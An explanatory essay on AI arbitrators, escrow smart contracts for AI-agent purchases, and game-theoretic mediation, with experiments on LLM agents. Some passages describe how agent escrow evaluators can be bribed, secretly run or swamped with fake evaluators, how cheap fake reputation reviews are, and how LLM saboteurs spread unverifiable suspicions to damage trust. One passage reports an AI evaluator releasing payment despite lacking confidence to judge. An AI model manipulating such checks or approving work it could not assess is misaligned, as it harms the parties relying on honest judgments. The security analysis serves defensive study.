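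### Could the parties appoint an AI alone?

The argument for allowing this rests on consent. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that the Federal Arbitration Act basically requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements and awards according to their terms. The 1925 Act does not clearly define arbitration, but the Supreme Court has described it as a private process, based on a written contract and consent, before a neutral third party. Software could arguably be that third party, and section 10 of the Act does not list the use of a machine arbitrator among the grounds for annulling an award. On this view, if two companies name an AI as arbitrator in their contract, courts should enforce its ruling.

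Schmitz nevertheless considers it questionable whether a court would enforce an award that no human had signed. One difficulty is that the Act's few protections seem to assume a human arbitrator. A court can annul an award for corruption or evident partiality, grounds that suit an arbitrator who took a bribe or owns shares in one of the companies. The meaning of partiality is less clear for a model whose rulings favour contractors because contractors won most of the cases in its training data. The losing party might never discover this bias, and could not ask the model to disclose it as a human arbitrator must disclose a financial interest.

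Consent can also be weak. Both sides must opt in to the AI Arbitrator, but Quinn Emanuel notes that they can do so before any dispute exists. This may be harmless between two construction firms with lawyers, but the association expects the tool to reach consumer and employment disputes eventually. In those disputes, the company usually writes the contract and the other side signs it or goes elsewhere. The association also applies the version of its rules in force when someone files the case, not the version in force when the parties signed, so someone who agrees to the process today cannot be sure that the human arbitrator's role will be the same when a dispute arises.

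Some laws rule out AI arbitrators directly. France's code of civil procedure, for example, allows only a natural person to arbitrate a domestic case. California has instead restricted how human arbitrators may use AI. Under SB 574, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, an arbitrator may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. Arbitrators also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the case record without first telling the parties. According to GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), which reproduces the text, California bills signed this year usually take effect on 1 January 2027, so this one should too.

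The American Arbitration Association opposed the bill, which may prevent the use of its AI Arbitrator in California. When the bill was still before the legislature, Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) concluded that arbitrations based in the state would be unable to use the tool. Legislators later removed some of the wording, including a ban on delegating any task that could influence a decision, but they kept the ban on delegating "any part" of the decision-making. The association could argue that its human arbitrators delegate nothing, because the parties themselves ask the AI for a draft and the human then decides. That argument is awkward because the association's own rules call the draft a preliminary decision. It is also unclear whether the ban applies when the parties appoint an AI as their only arbitrator, since there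 is then no human arbitrator to delegate anything.

The California law may not settle the question either. Horton warned that a categorical state ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, which overrides state policies that interfere with arbitration's fundamental attributes. The Supreme Court would then have to decide whether a human arbitrator is one of those attributes or whether requiring one obstructs what the parties agreed to.

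Because arbitration is private, it is hard to tell whether any service already issues awards without a human signature. The AI Arbitrator does not, and human arbitrators issued the awards in the Quebec and Valve cases.

An award made by an AI alone would face a further obstacle if the loser's assets were abroad. Most countries enforce foreign awards under a treaty, the New York Convention. Wolters Kluwer's analysis finds that the ground used in Quebec closely resembles one in the Convention, which lets a court refuse an award if the arbitration departed from the agreed procedure. That ground would probably not help the loser if the parties had agreed to an AI arbitrator, because using one would follow their procedure. But a court may also refuse an award that conflicts with its country's public policy. The Quebec Superior Court worried that people would lose confidence in the justice system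 if they believed an opaque machine had made a decision, and a foreign judge with the same worry might refuse to enforce the award. A contractor could then hold an award that is valid in one country but be unable to collect in the country where the customer keeps its money.

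## What changes when the intermediary holds the money or carries out the deal?

When an intermediary already holds the disputed money, it can pay the winner directly, so the winner doesn't have to collect from the loser. A loser who wants to contest the outcome has to sue, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much is at stake.

In the dispute over the chairs, the buyer had a 60% chance of winning in court, and a lawsuit would cost each side $3,000. Suppose a marketplace holds the payment and its terms let it decide who gets it. If it pays the seller, suing makes sense for the buyer only if 60% of the disputed sum is more than $3,000, so the order must be over $5,000. If it refunds the buyer, the seller has only a 40% chance in court and needs more than $7,500 at stake. On a $4,000 order, the marketplace's decision is therefore final in practice either way, although neither side has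 given up the right to sue. On a $6,000 order, it would be worth suing for the buyer if the marketplace paid the seller, but not for the seller if it refunded the buyer.

Even without an intermediary, whichever side holds the money has an advantage in a dispute. A buyer who pays in advance must sue for a refund, and a seller who ships on credit must sue for the price. When a marketplace holds the payment, neither side has this advantage, but the marketplace can give it to either.

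### Limiting what the holder can do

The parties must trust such a marketplace to judge fairly and also not to steal or lose the money. Circle's *Refund Protocol* (2025) is an attempt to remove the need to trust an intermediary with the money. Circle issues USDC, a digital token worth one dollar. As with cash, a buyer who pays in such tokens has no card company to ask for a refund. Circle's researchers wrote a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds funds and releases them automatically under fixed rules. An outside arbiter can order a refund but cannot send the money to an address of its own choosing.

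If the restaurant paid for its chairs this way, the program would record the seller's address, the amount and an address for refunds, then hold the money for a fixed lockup period. During that time, the seller could agree to a refund or the arbiter could impose one. If neither did, the seller could withdraw the money after the lockup without anyone's approval. The buyer can't stop the payment alone and has to persuade the seller or the arbiter in time. A restaurant owner who noticed the wobble after the seller had withdrawn the money would probably have to sue.

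The arbiter can repair some mistakes. It may let a seller withdraw early for a fee. If a refund then falls due and the seller's balance is too low, the arbiter can pay the buyer itself and record a debt to be repaid from the seller's future sales. It cannot take a refund back from a buyer. The code in Circle's post also refunds a payment in full or not at all, so an arbiter could not return only $8,000 of the $10,000. Circle acknowledges that a dishonest arbiter could still profit by buying goods through a separate address, keeping them and approving its own refund.

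### Escrow for purchases by AI agents

AI agents can now hire and pay each other, but according to *TessPay* (2026), today's payment systems have no good way to resolve disputes over such purchases. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that because nobody can sue an agent or compel it to testify, a smart contract should serve as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court at once. In the paper's example, one agent pays into the contract, and another performs a computation and submits a cryptographic proof that it did so. If the proof passes the contract's check, the contract pays the second agent, and nobody can stop the payment.

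This argument leaves out the people and companies that own the agents, whom a court can sometimes reach. The method also applies only to work that a program can check, and no cryptographic proof can show that a report on chair suppliers is good.

For work of that kind, *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, adds a judge called the evaluator. Say the restaurant owner's agent hires a research agent to compare chair suppliers for $50. The owner's agent, as the client, names an evaluator when it creates the job and then pays the $50 into the contract. It cannot then take the money back, which protects the research agent from a client who reads the report and then cancels. Once the research agent submits the report, the evaluator can approve it, which sends the research agent the $50 minus any fees, or reject it, which returns the $50 to the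 client. If the evaluator has done neither by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the client. All three outcomes are final, with no appeal.

The client can name itself as the evaluator and then decide whether to pay for work it has already received. An outside evaluator may instead favor approving the work. The reference code lets the platform set an evaluator's fee, which comes out of the payment to the research agent, so an evaluator who rejects the report earns nothing.

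*SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026), which tested the escrow, also notes that an evaluator can approve a job after the deadline if nobody has claimed the refund yet. If an approval and a refund claim arrive together, whichever the blockchain processes first decides who gets the $50. The tests also included an evaluator program that recalculates the answer and so needs no judgment. That suited the test tasks, computing digital fingerprints of documents, but it would not help with the report on suppliers.

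Developers have begun to try AI evaluators. In the *ERC-8183* discussion thread, one developer described a test in which three LLMs judged the same piece of work. Two approved it, but the third found the evidence insufficient, which put the combined score below the evaluator's threshold. The evaluator rejected the work, so the worker wasn't paid. Another post in the thread discusses a test job in which an evaluator approved the work, releasing the payment, despite having too little confidence to judge it. The standard gives an evaluator no way to abstain, and this one apparently stood to lose a deposit if it let the deadline pass. A human mediator who is unsure what a claim is worth can tell the parties so and leave the money where it is.

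The sums are small so far. A participant in the *ERC-8183* thread called one deployment the first they knew of in production. Its developer was advising users to keep less than $100 in each wallet until an outside audit was done.

### Who checks the evaluator?

Anyone who controls the evaluator also controls the payment. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) lists several ways to exploit this. A worker could bribe the evaluator or secretly run it. An attacker could also flood the selection pool with its own evaluators, or insert one while the blockchain is still processing the assignment.

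Crapis and colleagues advise using reputation or deposits to guard against bad evaluators on valuable jobs, and suggest a public registry called ERC-8004 for the reputations. That registry is a poor safeguard at present. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined its records on three blockchains up to May 2026. Depending on the blockchain, 59% to 91% of the reviewers behaved like fake accounts acting together. Faking or ruining a reputation typically cost less than six cents.

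One proposal in the *ERC-8183* thread would add an appeal, in which two of three reviewers could decide the outcome. It would also make the worker post a bond that goes to the client if the work fails. An appeal would help only if the contract kept the money, or a large enough bond, until the reviewers decided.

The evaluator may also depend on someone else's records. The *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) covers purchases that a seller fulfils later, such as bookings. A buyer's agent authorises a payment within its owner's spending limit, and a smart contract holds the money. An operator then releases it to the seller or cancels the charge. A deployment may add an arbiter, who can resolve a challenge during a set window. But the protocol treats the seller's booking system as authoritative on whether the seller delivered and how much is refundable, which leaves much of the real authority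 with the seller's database. If a hotel's system records a stay that never happened, the operator has the formal authority to cancel the charge but no evidence that it should.

### Which side silence favours

The default outcome when nobody acts matters because people miss deadlines and software fails. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes treating an agent's work as successful unless the client objects within a set period. The agent puts up a deposit before starting, and the client must match it to object, so a client without the cash could not object. If automatic checks cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents rules and the contract moves the money. A client who finds a mistake after the period ends can damage the agent's reputation but has no claim on the money in escrow.

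*AESP* (2026), a design for supervising one's own purchasing agents, has the opposite default. An agent must get its owner's signed approval before doing anything that breaks the owner's rules. If the owner does not answer within the time limit, normally 30 minutes, the design treats the silence as a refusal. This check happens before any money moves, and the design leaves escrow to other software.

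| Arrangement | Who can stop payment to the seller | If nobody acts | Can anyone reverse the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator's proposal | Either party | No deal | There is nothing to reverse |
| Circle's refund contract | The seller or the arbiter | The seller can withdraw after the lockup | The arbiter can refund a buyer after an early withdrawal, but cannot undo a refund |
| Job escrow of Crapis and colleagues | The evaluator | Anyone can trigger a refund after the deadline | No |
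| *Intelligent AI Delegation* | The client, by objecting in time and posting a deposit | The agent gets paid | Not through the escrow |

A party to a mediation can refuse by doing nothing, but a client under the last arrangement who wants to refuse has to notice the problem, come up with the deposit and object before the deadline.

### A mediator that plays for both sides

The intermediaries above mostly judge work already delivered. In game theory, an executing mediator makes the moves itself and does not need to judge anything. Monderer and Tennenholtz, who published a full treatment in 2009, were looking for ways to make cooperation stable among self-interested players.

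The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each start with 1 point. Each can cooperate by spending the point to give the other player 2 points, or defect by keeping it. If both spend, each ends with 2, and if both keep, each ends with 1. If only one spends, the spender ends with 0 and the other with 3.

A mediator who can only give advice would tell both players to cooperate. If the other player follows this advice, defecting earns 3 points and cooperating earns 2. If the other player ignores it, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more either way, and the advice doesn't change the payoffs, so a player who cares only about points will ignore it. Advice can be enough in some other games.

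An executing mediator instead offers to play for anyone who delegates to it, and announces its rule beforehand. If both players delegate, it cooperates for both, but if only one does, it defects for that player. The table shows one player's points for each combination of choices.

| The player's choice | Other player cooperates | Other player defects | Other player delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
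| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse than acting alone. If the other player acts alone, the mediator defects, as a self-interested player would have done anyway. If the other player also delegates, each earns 2 points, while a player who defected instead would earn only 1.

Cooperation depends on the mediator defecting when only one player delegates. If it cooperated in that case, the other player could defect and earn 3, so self-interested players would go back to defecting. Even with this rule, if each player expects the other to defect without delegating, delegating and defecting both earn 1, so neither gains by delegating and cooperation may still fail.

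Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, stresses that this mediator cannot force anyone to use it. It also has no discretion, because its rule is fixed and public. Unlike an arbitrator, who decides the outcome but doesn't move the money, this mediator only carries the outcome out.

A mediator that chooses its own moves has to give players a reason to participate. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained an AI mediator by trial and error alongside the AI agents that could use it. When they trained it only to maximise the agents' total score, agents could refuse to delegate, either because the mediator's goals conflicted with their own or because they could exploit the agents that had delegated. The researchers fixed this by also training the mediator to make delegating worthwhile for each agent. In longer games, they varied how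 many moves each delegation covered. Longer delegations gave the mediator more power to raise the total score, but agents had to wait longer before they could withdraw.

### Do LLM agents use an executing mediator?

In April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues reported how LLM agents behave when they can delegate to such a mediator. They tested six agents built on five models from 2025 or earlier, running one model both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The agents played four games, with instructions to maximise their own points. The first was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. In the second, two sellers were tempted to undercut each other's prices. In the third, three players could pay into a common pot that grew by half and was then split equally. In the fourth, a player could entrust money to another who might not share the returns.

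Before playing with a mediator, each agent proposed a rule for it, and the agents voted on which to use. Tewolde and colleagues also tested contracts, which make players pay each other depending on their moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract could make anyone who defects pay the other player 2 points. Cooperating would then earn 2 points and defecting 1, whatever the other player did. Players could refuse a contract, but once everyone accepted it, the payments were automatic.

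The researchers put all four games on one scale, where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates fully. The average score was 0.07 with no mechanism, 0.70 with mediation and 0.80 with contracts. It was 0.59 when players faced the same partner repeatedly, and 0.32 at best when partners changed but players could see their records.

Contracts scored higher than mediation largely because two of the models were bad at delegating. With mediation, GPT-4o averaged 0.24 and a small Qwen model 0.58, while the other four agents scored between 0.76 and 0.87. GPT-4o sometimes concluded that delegating was its best move, but then picked a move at random to stay unpredictable. In a simulated population that gradually switched to the agents with the best scores, mediation and contracts both reached about 1.00.

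### A market with saboteurs

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) studies the question in a setting closer to a real market. In its simulation, 18 LLM agents traded three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could make one good and lost 1 point for each unit it made, but earned 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. After round 50, the researchers added three waves of saboteurs that always cheated. By the end, 16 of the 34 traders were saboteurs.

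Ng and Shen let all the agents talk to each other, and compared talk alone with talk plus one of seven mechanisms. With the executing mediator, each side could delegate a trade. If both did, the exchange went through and neither could cheat. With contracts, an agent that broke its promise lost 6 points. With the complaints judge, a victim of cheating could give up 1 point to file a complaint. If the judge found the other agent guilty, that agent lost 5 points and the victim received 3.

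| Added mechanism | Honest agents' average utility, rounds 1–50 (no saboteurs) | Over all 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Executing mediator | 359 | 1,556 |
| None (talk only) | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 1,130 |
| Complaints judge | 206 | 852 |

The comparison between the mediator and the judge fits the point about who has to act, because the mediator prevents the loss, while the judge waits for a victim to complain. Ng and Shen report that the filing fee and a 2-point fine for invalid complaints discouraged victims, so few cheats faced a complaint. But this cannot explain the whole gap. Agents with a judge were already earning about a third less than agents with talk alone in the first 50 rounds, before any saboteurs arrived. A complaints system that agents seldom use should not reduce their earnings that much, so something else probably differed between the runs.

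Each figure comes from a single run, and another result suggests how much such figures can vary. When Ng and Shen replaced the simple saboteurs with LLMs that had basic instructions to do damage, the honest agents earned 1,773, or 14% more than before. The researchers think the LLMs accidentally made the market livelier, but the increase could have been chance. The mediator's lead over talk alone was 29%, which is less likely to be chance but still could be.

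The agents' instructions may have helped the mediator too. They included a sample rule that carried out a trade if both sides delegated and cancelled it if only one did. They also seem to have described delegating as an agent's strongest tool against cheating. Agents that could only talk received no comparable advice.

The mediator protected trades but not the trust that leads agents to trade. In the most damaging attack, LLM saboteurs sent honest traders messages that cited real past trades and added suspicions nobody could check, such as a claim that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. They also made tempting offers and then cheated. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367, and over the full run their utility fell by 13%.

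### The missing comparison

Neither study tested a mediator that only gives advice. Tewolde and colleagues deliberately left it out because defecting remains the better move even when a mediator recommends cooperating. That reasoning holds for perfectly self-interested players, but not all of their agents behaved that way. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games without any mechanism, so it might well have followed a neutral adviser's recommendation. Ng and Shen's traders could advise each other, but none of them was neutral because each had something to sell.

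The rise from 0.07 to 0.70 is therefore the gain from adding an executing mediator where there was nothing before, and the rise from 1,209 to 1,556 is the gain from adding one where rivals could already talk. Neutral advice alone might have produced some of either gain. A fair test would run the same games with a mediator that recommends the same moves but leaves the players to make them.

The results also don't show that more binding power is always better. Contracts are binding too, and they did best in the first study but worse than talk alone in the second. In Ng and Shen's market, 21% of the signed contracts that fell due ended in a breach despite the penalty. Traders could still trade without a contract, but to use one they first had to propose, review and sign it. There were only 2,717 trades in total in the market with contracts, against 12,563 with talk alone, so the effort of using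 a mechanism may matter as much as how strongly it binds people.

In both studies, the LLMs were the parties and the mediator was a fixed rule, so neither study can show how well an AI would decide what to do with other people's money. The AI evaluator that rejected work two of its three models had approved has to make that decision.

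## Does a third party need binding power to settle a dispute?

Neutral advice can't help self-interested players in the prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by defecting, whatever the adviser says. Many other disputes fail to settle because each side knows something the other doesn't about its own position, such as how good its evidence is or how long it can keep fighting, and has a motive to exaggerate. In Hörner, Morelli and Squintani's model of such disputes (*Mediation and Peace*, 2015), a third party doesn't need binding power, because a mediator who can only recommend a split keeps the peace exactly as often as an arbitrator who can impose one.

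They wrote about countries because no court can bind a sovereign state, but they note that economists explain failed lawsuits and strikes the same way.

### Why the weak claim to be strong

Two countries dispute a prize worth 1. A war would reduce it to 0.7. Each country is strong or weak with equal probability, and knows only its own strength. In a war, a strong country takes the whole 0.7 from a weak one, while two countries of equal strength get 0.35 each. Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) later used these numbers to test the model on real players in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*.

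War wastes 0.3, so some peaceful split always leaves both countries better off. But a strong country does not know its opponent's strength. Fighting would earn it 0.7 against a weak opponent and 0.35 against a strong one, or 0.525 on average, so it turns down an equal split. If a mediator always proposed equal shares, only the one pair in four where both countries are weak would settle. The best fixed proposal gives 0.7 to one country and 0.3 to the other, regardless of their strength. It fails whenever the country offered 0.3 is strong, so half of the disputes still end in war.

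A mediator who knew each country's strength could do better. She can ask each one privately, but a weak country will be tempted to say it is strong to get a larger share. Since she can't punish anyone, she can discourage the lie only by making it risky. When both countries claim to be strong, she sometimes quits and lets them fight, so a weak country that lied may end up fighting a strong one and getting nothing.

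### One case worked through

The table shows the best scheme for an arbitrator, for a mediator who sometimes hides a country's weakness from its opponent, and for a mediator whose proposals always reveal it.

| Pair | How often it occurs | Arbitrator | Mediator who hides weakness | Mediator who reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 25% | Equal split | Equal split | Equal split |
| One strong, one weak | 50% | 0.625 / 0.375 | 0.7 / 0.3 with probability 0.625, otherwise an equal split | 0.7 / 0.3 |
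| Both strong | 25% | Equal split half the time, otherwise war | Equal split half the time, otherwise she quits | Equal split one time in five, otherwise she quits |
| Disputes that end in war | | 12.5% | 12.5% | 20% |

(The 0.625 in the arbitrator's column is a share of the prize and the one in the mediator's column is a probability. With these numbers they happen to coincide.)

The mediator's scheme works only if weak countries admit their weakness and everyone accepts what she proposes. A weak country that is honest gets 0.5 against another weak one. Against a strong one, it gets 0.3 with probability 0.625 and 0.5 otherwise, which averages 0.375. Its overall average is 0.4375. If it claims to be strong, it averages 0.625 against a weak opponent. Against a strong opponent, it gets 0.5 half the time and loses everything in a war the other half, which averages 0.25. Its overall average is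 still 0.4375, so it gains nothing by lying.

A strong country that the mediator offers 0.7 has no reason to fight, because a war could not give it more. A strong country offered an equal split might gain more by fighting, because its opponent could be weak. It receives this offer either when its opponent is also strong and the mediator has not quit, or when its opponent is weak and the mediator is hiding that. Given the offer, the chance that the opponent is weak is 3 in 7. Fighting would bring 0.7 against a weak opponent and 0.35 against a strong one, which averages 0.5, the same as accepting.

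The arbitrator can give the strong country a share of 0.625 and enforce that share. A mediator who proposed 0.625 would fail, because the strong country would infer from the unequal offer that its opponent was weak and go to war for 0.7. The mediator instead offers sometimes 0.7 and sometimes 0.5, in proportions that average 0.625, and hides the opponent's weakness whenever she offers 0.5. This works because the model assumes that countries care only about their average share.

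If the mediator could not hide anything, she would have to offer the strong country 0.7 every time. Weak countries would then gain more by claiming to be strong. To keep them honest, she would have to quit four times in five when both countries claim to be strong, instead of half the time, and war would follow in 20% of disputes. Countries that declare their strength directly to each other have the same problem. Hörner and colleagues show that simple forms of direct talk cannot do better than this, but they did not rule out that long exchanges with more complicated messages might.

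With this prize and this cost of war, hiding information helps only when the chance that a country is strong is between 40% and about 57%. Below that range, the mediator's best scheme reveals everything, and the countries can do as well by talking directly. Above it, a strong country expects so little from a war that it accepts an equal split without a mediator.

### The threat to walk away

Mediation works here only if the mediator really quits when both countries claim to be strong, even though she would then rather propose an equal split, which both would accept. If weak countries knew that she always gave in, claiming strength would get them about 0.56 instead of 0.44, so they would all claim it and she would learn nothing. Hörner and colleagues conclude that a mediator who cannot commit to quitting may be no better than direct talk.

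An arbitrator who cannot commit to stepping aside, and so always imposes some split, does even worse. If she gave more than 0.5 to a country that claimed to be strong when its opponent was weak, every country would claim to be strong, so she can't offer anyone more than that. A strong country expects 0.525 from war, so it stays away from arbitration, and her binding power is useless in this model.

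Whether a mediator can do as well as an arbitrator also depends on when the parties agree to arbitrate. The countries in the model already know their own strength when they decide whether to take part. But the restaurant owner and the furniture maker signed their arbitration clause before they had a dispute, when neither could know how strong its case would be. At that stage, both would gain from appointing an arbitrator who always split the prize equally, because each would be sure of 0.5 and they would never fight. A mediator could not guarantee that split, because a side that later turned out to be strong would refuse it. Binding power therefore adds more to an ordinary commercial contract than it does in the model.

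### Influence without the power to bind

This mediator has no money or army and knows only what the countries tell her. Her influence comes from controlling what each learns about the other. In 18.75% of disputes, a strong country accepts half of the prize from a weak one, although it could have gotten 0.7 of the prize by fighting. It would have refused if it had known that its opponent was weak.

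The mediator doesn't need to lie to bring this about. Both countries know her scheme, and a strong country that accepts half judges its chances correctly on average. It remains free to refuse throughout, but whoever designs the scheme determines which facts it has when it decides. An AI mediator that interviews each party privately has the same influence. Adri gives up part of that influence by showing each party how the other voted on its proposal.

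Hörner and colleagues cite figures that mediators took part in 30% of international crises between 1918 and 2001 and in 46% of those after 1990. They suggest that mediation may be popular partly because confidential meetings are valuable, but its popularity is weak evidence that the meetings work as the model describes.

### A model in which binding power does help

*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) studies a dispute in which only one party has private information and the other makes the decision. Suppose a contractor knows what a kitchen repair will cost, and the owner sets the budget. The cost is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100,000. The owner wants the budget to match the cost, while the contractor wants it to be $20,000 higher. Each party's loss grows with the square of the gap between the budget and the figure it wants.

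The best arbitrator uses a simple rule with no randomness. The contractor gets whatever budget it asks for, up to $80,000. The owner overpays by $20,000 on most jobs but gets honest information in return. A mediator can't use this rule because the owner could subtract $20,000 from each recommendation, and the contractor would then inflate its requests.

The best mediator has to add some randomness to her recommendations. Under one optimal scheme, she recommends $20,000 when the contractor privately reports a cost below that figure. When it reports a higher cost, she recommends $60,000 with probability 15/16 and $20,000 otherwise. If she recommended $20,000 only for small jobs, the owner would work out that those jobs cost $10,000 on average and would pay only $10,000. Contractors whose jobs cost nearly $20,000 would then overstate their costs, and the scheme would fail. Because a few large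 jobs also get the $20,000 recommendation, the average cost of the jobs that receive it rises to exactly $20,000, and the owner has no reason to pay less.

| Who helps set the budget | Typical gap between budget and true cost |
|---|---|
| Arbitrator | $17,000 |
| Mediator | $23,000 |
| Nobody, but the contractor sends one direct message | $25,000 |
| Nobody, and the contractor says nothing | $29,000 |

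(The gaps are root mean squares, which give more weight to large misses.)

In this example, replacing a direct message with a mediator narrows the gap by about $2,000, and replacing the mediator with an arbitrator narrows it by another $6,000. Part of the difference from the war model is that randomness harms both the owner and the contractor but not the countries. The result of Hörner and colleagues therefore holds in some cases but not in general.

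In both models, a mediator has influence only because she controls the flow of information in a way that the parties cannot. Goltsman and colleagues point out that a mediator who just relayed or censored messages would add nothing here, because the contractor could censor its own. If the contractor wanted no more than $12,500 extra, two rounds of direct talk would do as well as the best mediator. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (2023) found that a mediator also adds nothing to a long enough conversation if one side knows everything relevant and the other has only two actions to choose from.

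### When each side hides its own costs

Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, found that this sort of mediator cannot help in a model where both countries know who would probably win a war but neither knows how much a war would hurt the other.

Suppose that countries A and B dispute something worth 1 to each of them. A would win a war 40% of the time, and the war would cost it 0.1, so it expects 0.3 from fighting. A war would cost B either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only B knows which. B would win 60% of the time, so it expects 0.5 from fighting if its cost is low and 0.1 if its cost is high. A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. If A demands 0.5, B always accepts. If A demands 0.9, B accepts only when its cost is high, so A gets 0.9 half the time and expects 0.3 from a war the other half. That averages 0.6, so A demands 0.9, and half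 of these disputes end in war.

A mediator might ask B about its cost and tell A. But a high-cost B would receive only 0.1 if it told the truth and 0.5 if it claimed a low cost, so it would lie to the mediator for the same reason it would lie to A. If the mediator promised to keep the answer secret, B could safely be honest, but A would learn nothing and would still demand 0.9. Fey and Ramsay proved that in any such crisis where each country may reject a settlement and fight, mediation can produce only outcomes that direct talk could also produce, regardless of what the mediator wants or how many meetings she holds.

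When a country's strength is hidden, confidentiality can save a settlement, because learning that an opponent is weak makes fighting more attractive. Confidentiality doesn't help when the secret is B's cost of fighting, because that cost doesn't affect what A would get from a war. If A prefers a proposed split to fighting, it will still prefer it after learning B's cost.

Commercial disputes involve both kinds of secret. If the furniture maker has an internal email about faulty glue, it changes what each side can expect in court, whereas the size of the buyer's legal bill matters only to the buyer. In these models, a confidential mediator might use the first secret to reach a settlement that direct talks would miss, but would have no advantage over direct talks in handling the second. Yang and Nyarko cite Fey and Ramsay's result as a reason to doubt that a neutral third party is enough to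 get people to share private information. Their AI asked for that information only once the parties had a deal to fall back on.

A mediator with her own source of information avoids this problem. Fey and Ramsay's example is Robert Gates, who brought American intelligence and war-game results to India and Pakistan in 1990 to show both countries that they would not benefit from a war. They also cite a study by Savun, who predicted success for about 40% of mediators with good independent information and 1% of those with none. However, Savun inferred how well informed a mediator was from its embassies in the countries in conflict and its trade and alliances with them, and a major trading partner or ally also has leverage. In Fey and Ramsay's own analysis of 688 crises, mediators who only passed on information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended.

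These models also assume that each party already knows what a settlement is worth to it. Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024) drop that assumption in *Shuttle Diplomacy*. Their mediator goes back and forth between the parties, helping each to discover that value gradually. They show that this process can always reach an efficient settlement, while a single round of mediation can't.

### The scheme in the laboratory

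Casella and colleagues tested the war model on 144 people, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College. The prize was 100 points, and a fight reduced it to 70. Each player's chance of being strong in any round was 1 in 2 in half of the sessions and 1 in 3 in the other half. Players met a new partner every round.

Every player tried three arrangements. In direct talk, each of the two players said they were strong or weak, or stayed silent, and then demanded 30, 50 or 70 points or walked out. If their demands added up to more than 100, they fought. With the computer mediator, the players reported privately to a program, and each then accepted or refused its proposal. The program followed the optimal scheme, which everyone could see on a screen throughout. With the human mediator, another player took the program's place and could propose any of the same splits or quit.

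| | Direct talk | Human mediator | Computer mediator | Best case in theory, computer mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admitted it (1 in 2 strong) | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
| Disputes settled peacefully (1 in 2 strong) | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| Weak players who admitted it (1 in 3 strong) | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| Disputes settled peacefully (1 in 3 strong) | 49% | 40% | 46% | 77.8% |

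The computer made weak players much more honest, as the theory predicts, but did not make peace more common. The human mediators did significantly worse than direct talk. They had little training and no reputation to protect, and they found it hard to quit. When both players claimed to be strong and each had a 50% chance of being strong, a mediator following the optimal scheme would quit half the time, but the human mediators quit only 36%.

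Two things went wrong with the computer mediator in those sessions. Many weak players still claimed to be strong, so the program quit more often than it would have with honest players. And strong players who had reported truthfully accepted an equal split only 64% of the time. Weak players who had admitted their weakness accepted as little as 30 points in 89% of cases.

The strong players refuse because the scheme leaves their choice finely balanced. If everyone is honest, a strong player who is offered half does equally well by accepting and by fighting. Suppose that one weak player in ten lies. The chance that the opponent is weak rises from 43% to 44%, and fighting is now worth 50.3 points against 50 for accepting. This small advantage can lead all strong players to refuse. Once they expect each other to refuse, accepting matters only when the opponent is weak, and they do better by fighting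 a weak opponent than by accepting half. Casella and colleagues show that the same expectation can defeat the scheme even if nobody lies. With these numbers, the chance of peace would fall from 87.5% to about 56%.

Many strong players accepted half when theory said they should refuse. Most players also lost little by not choosing their best strategy. Given how the others behaved, the loss was less than 5% for 93% of strong players and 64% of weak ones. When a scheme leaves no margin for error, such small departures lead to a lot of extra fighting.

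But hiding information cannot be the whole explanation. In the sessions where only 1 player in 3 was strong, the best scheme reveals the opponent's type, yet the computer still did no better than direct talk. Strong players often claimed to be weak and then refused the resulting offer. They lost nothing by lying, since a strong player gets 70 points for beating a weak one, and an honest strong player could not have got more from the program.

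One possible remedy is to use the version that reveals weakness. When players have a 1 in 2 chance of being strong, this version should in theory bring peace in 80% of disputes instead of 87.5%, but a few lies do not give honest players a reason to refuse its proposals. Casella and colleagues did not test it in those sessions. They cite another experiment, by Blume, Lai and Lim, in which only one side had a secret. In that experiment, a mediator who garbled messages produced more honesty and moderately better results.

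The computer in this test only announced numbers. Unlike an LLM, it could not explain a proposal or calm anyone down, so the test is weak evidence of how persuasive an AI mediator would be. But it is a reason not to assume that people who confide more in a mediator will also settle more often.

### Missing information and broken promises

In all of these models, the countries divide the prize as agreed once they accept a settlement. Other disputes persist even though both sides know everything relevant, because one of them would gain by breaking the deal later. After a civil war, for example, rebels who hand in their weapons can't easily get them back if the government breaks its word. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma. A proposal alone cannot solve it, however well the mediator handles secrets.

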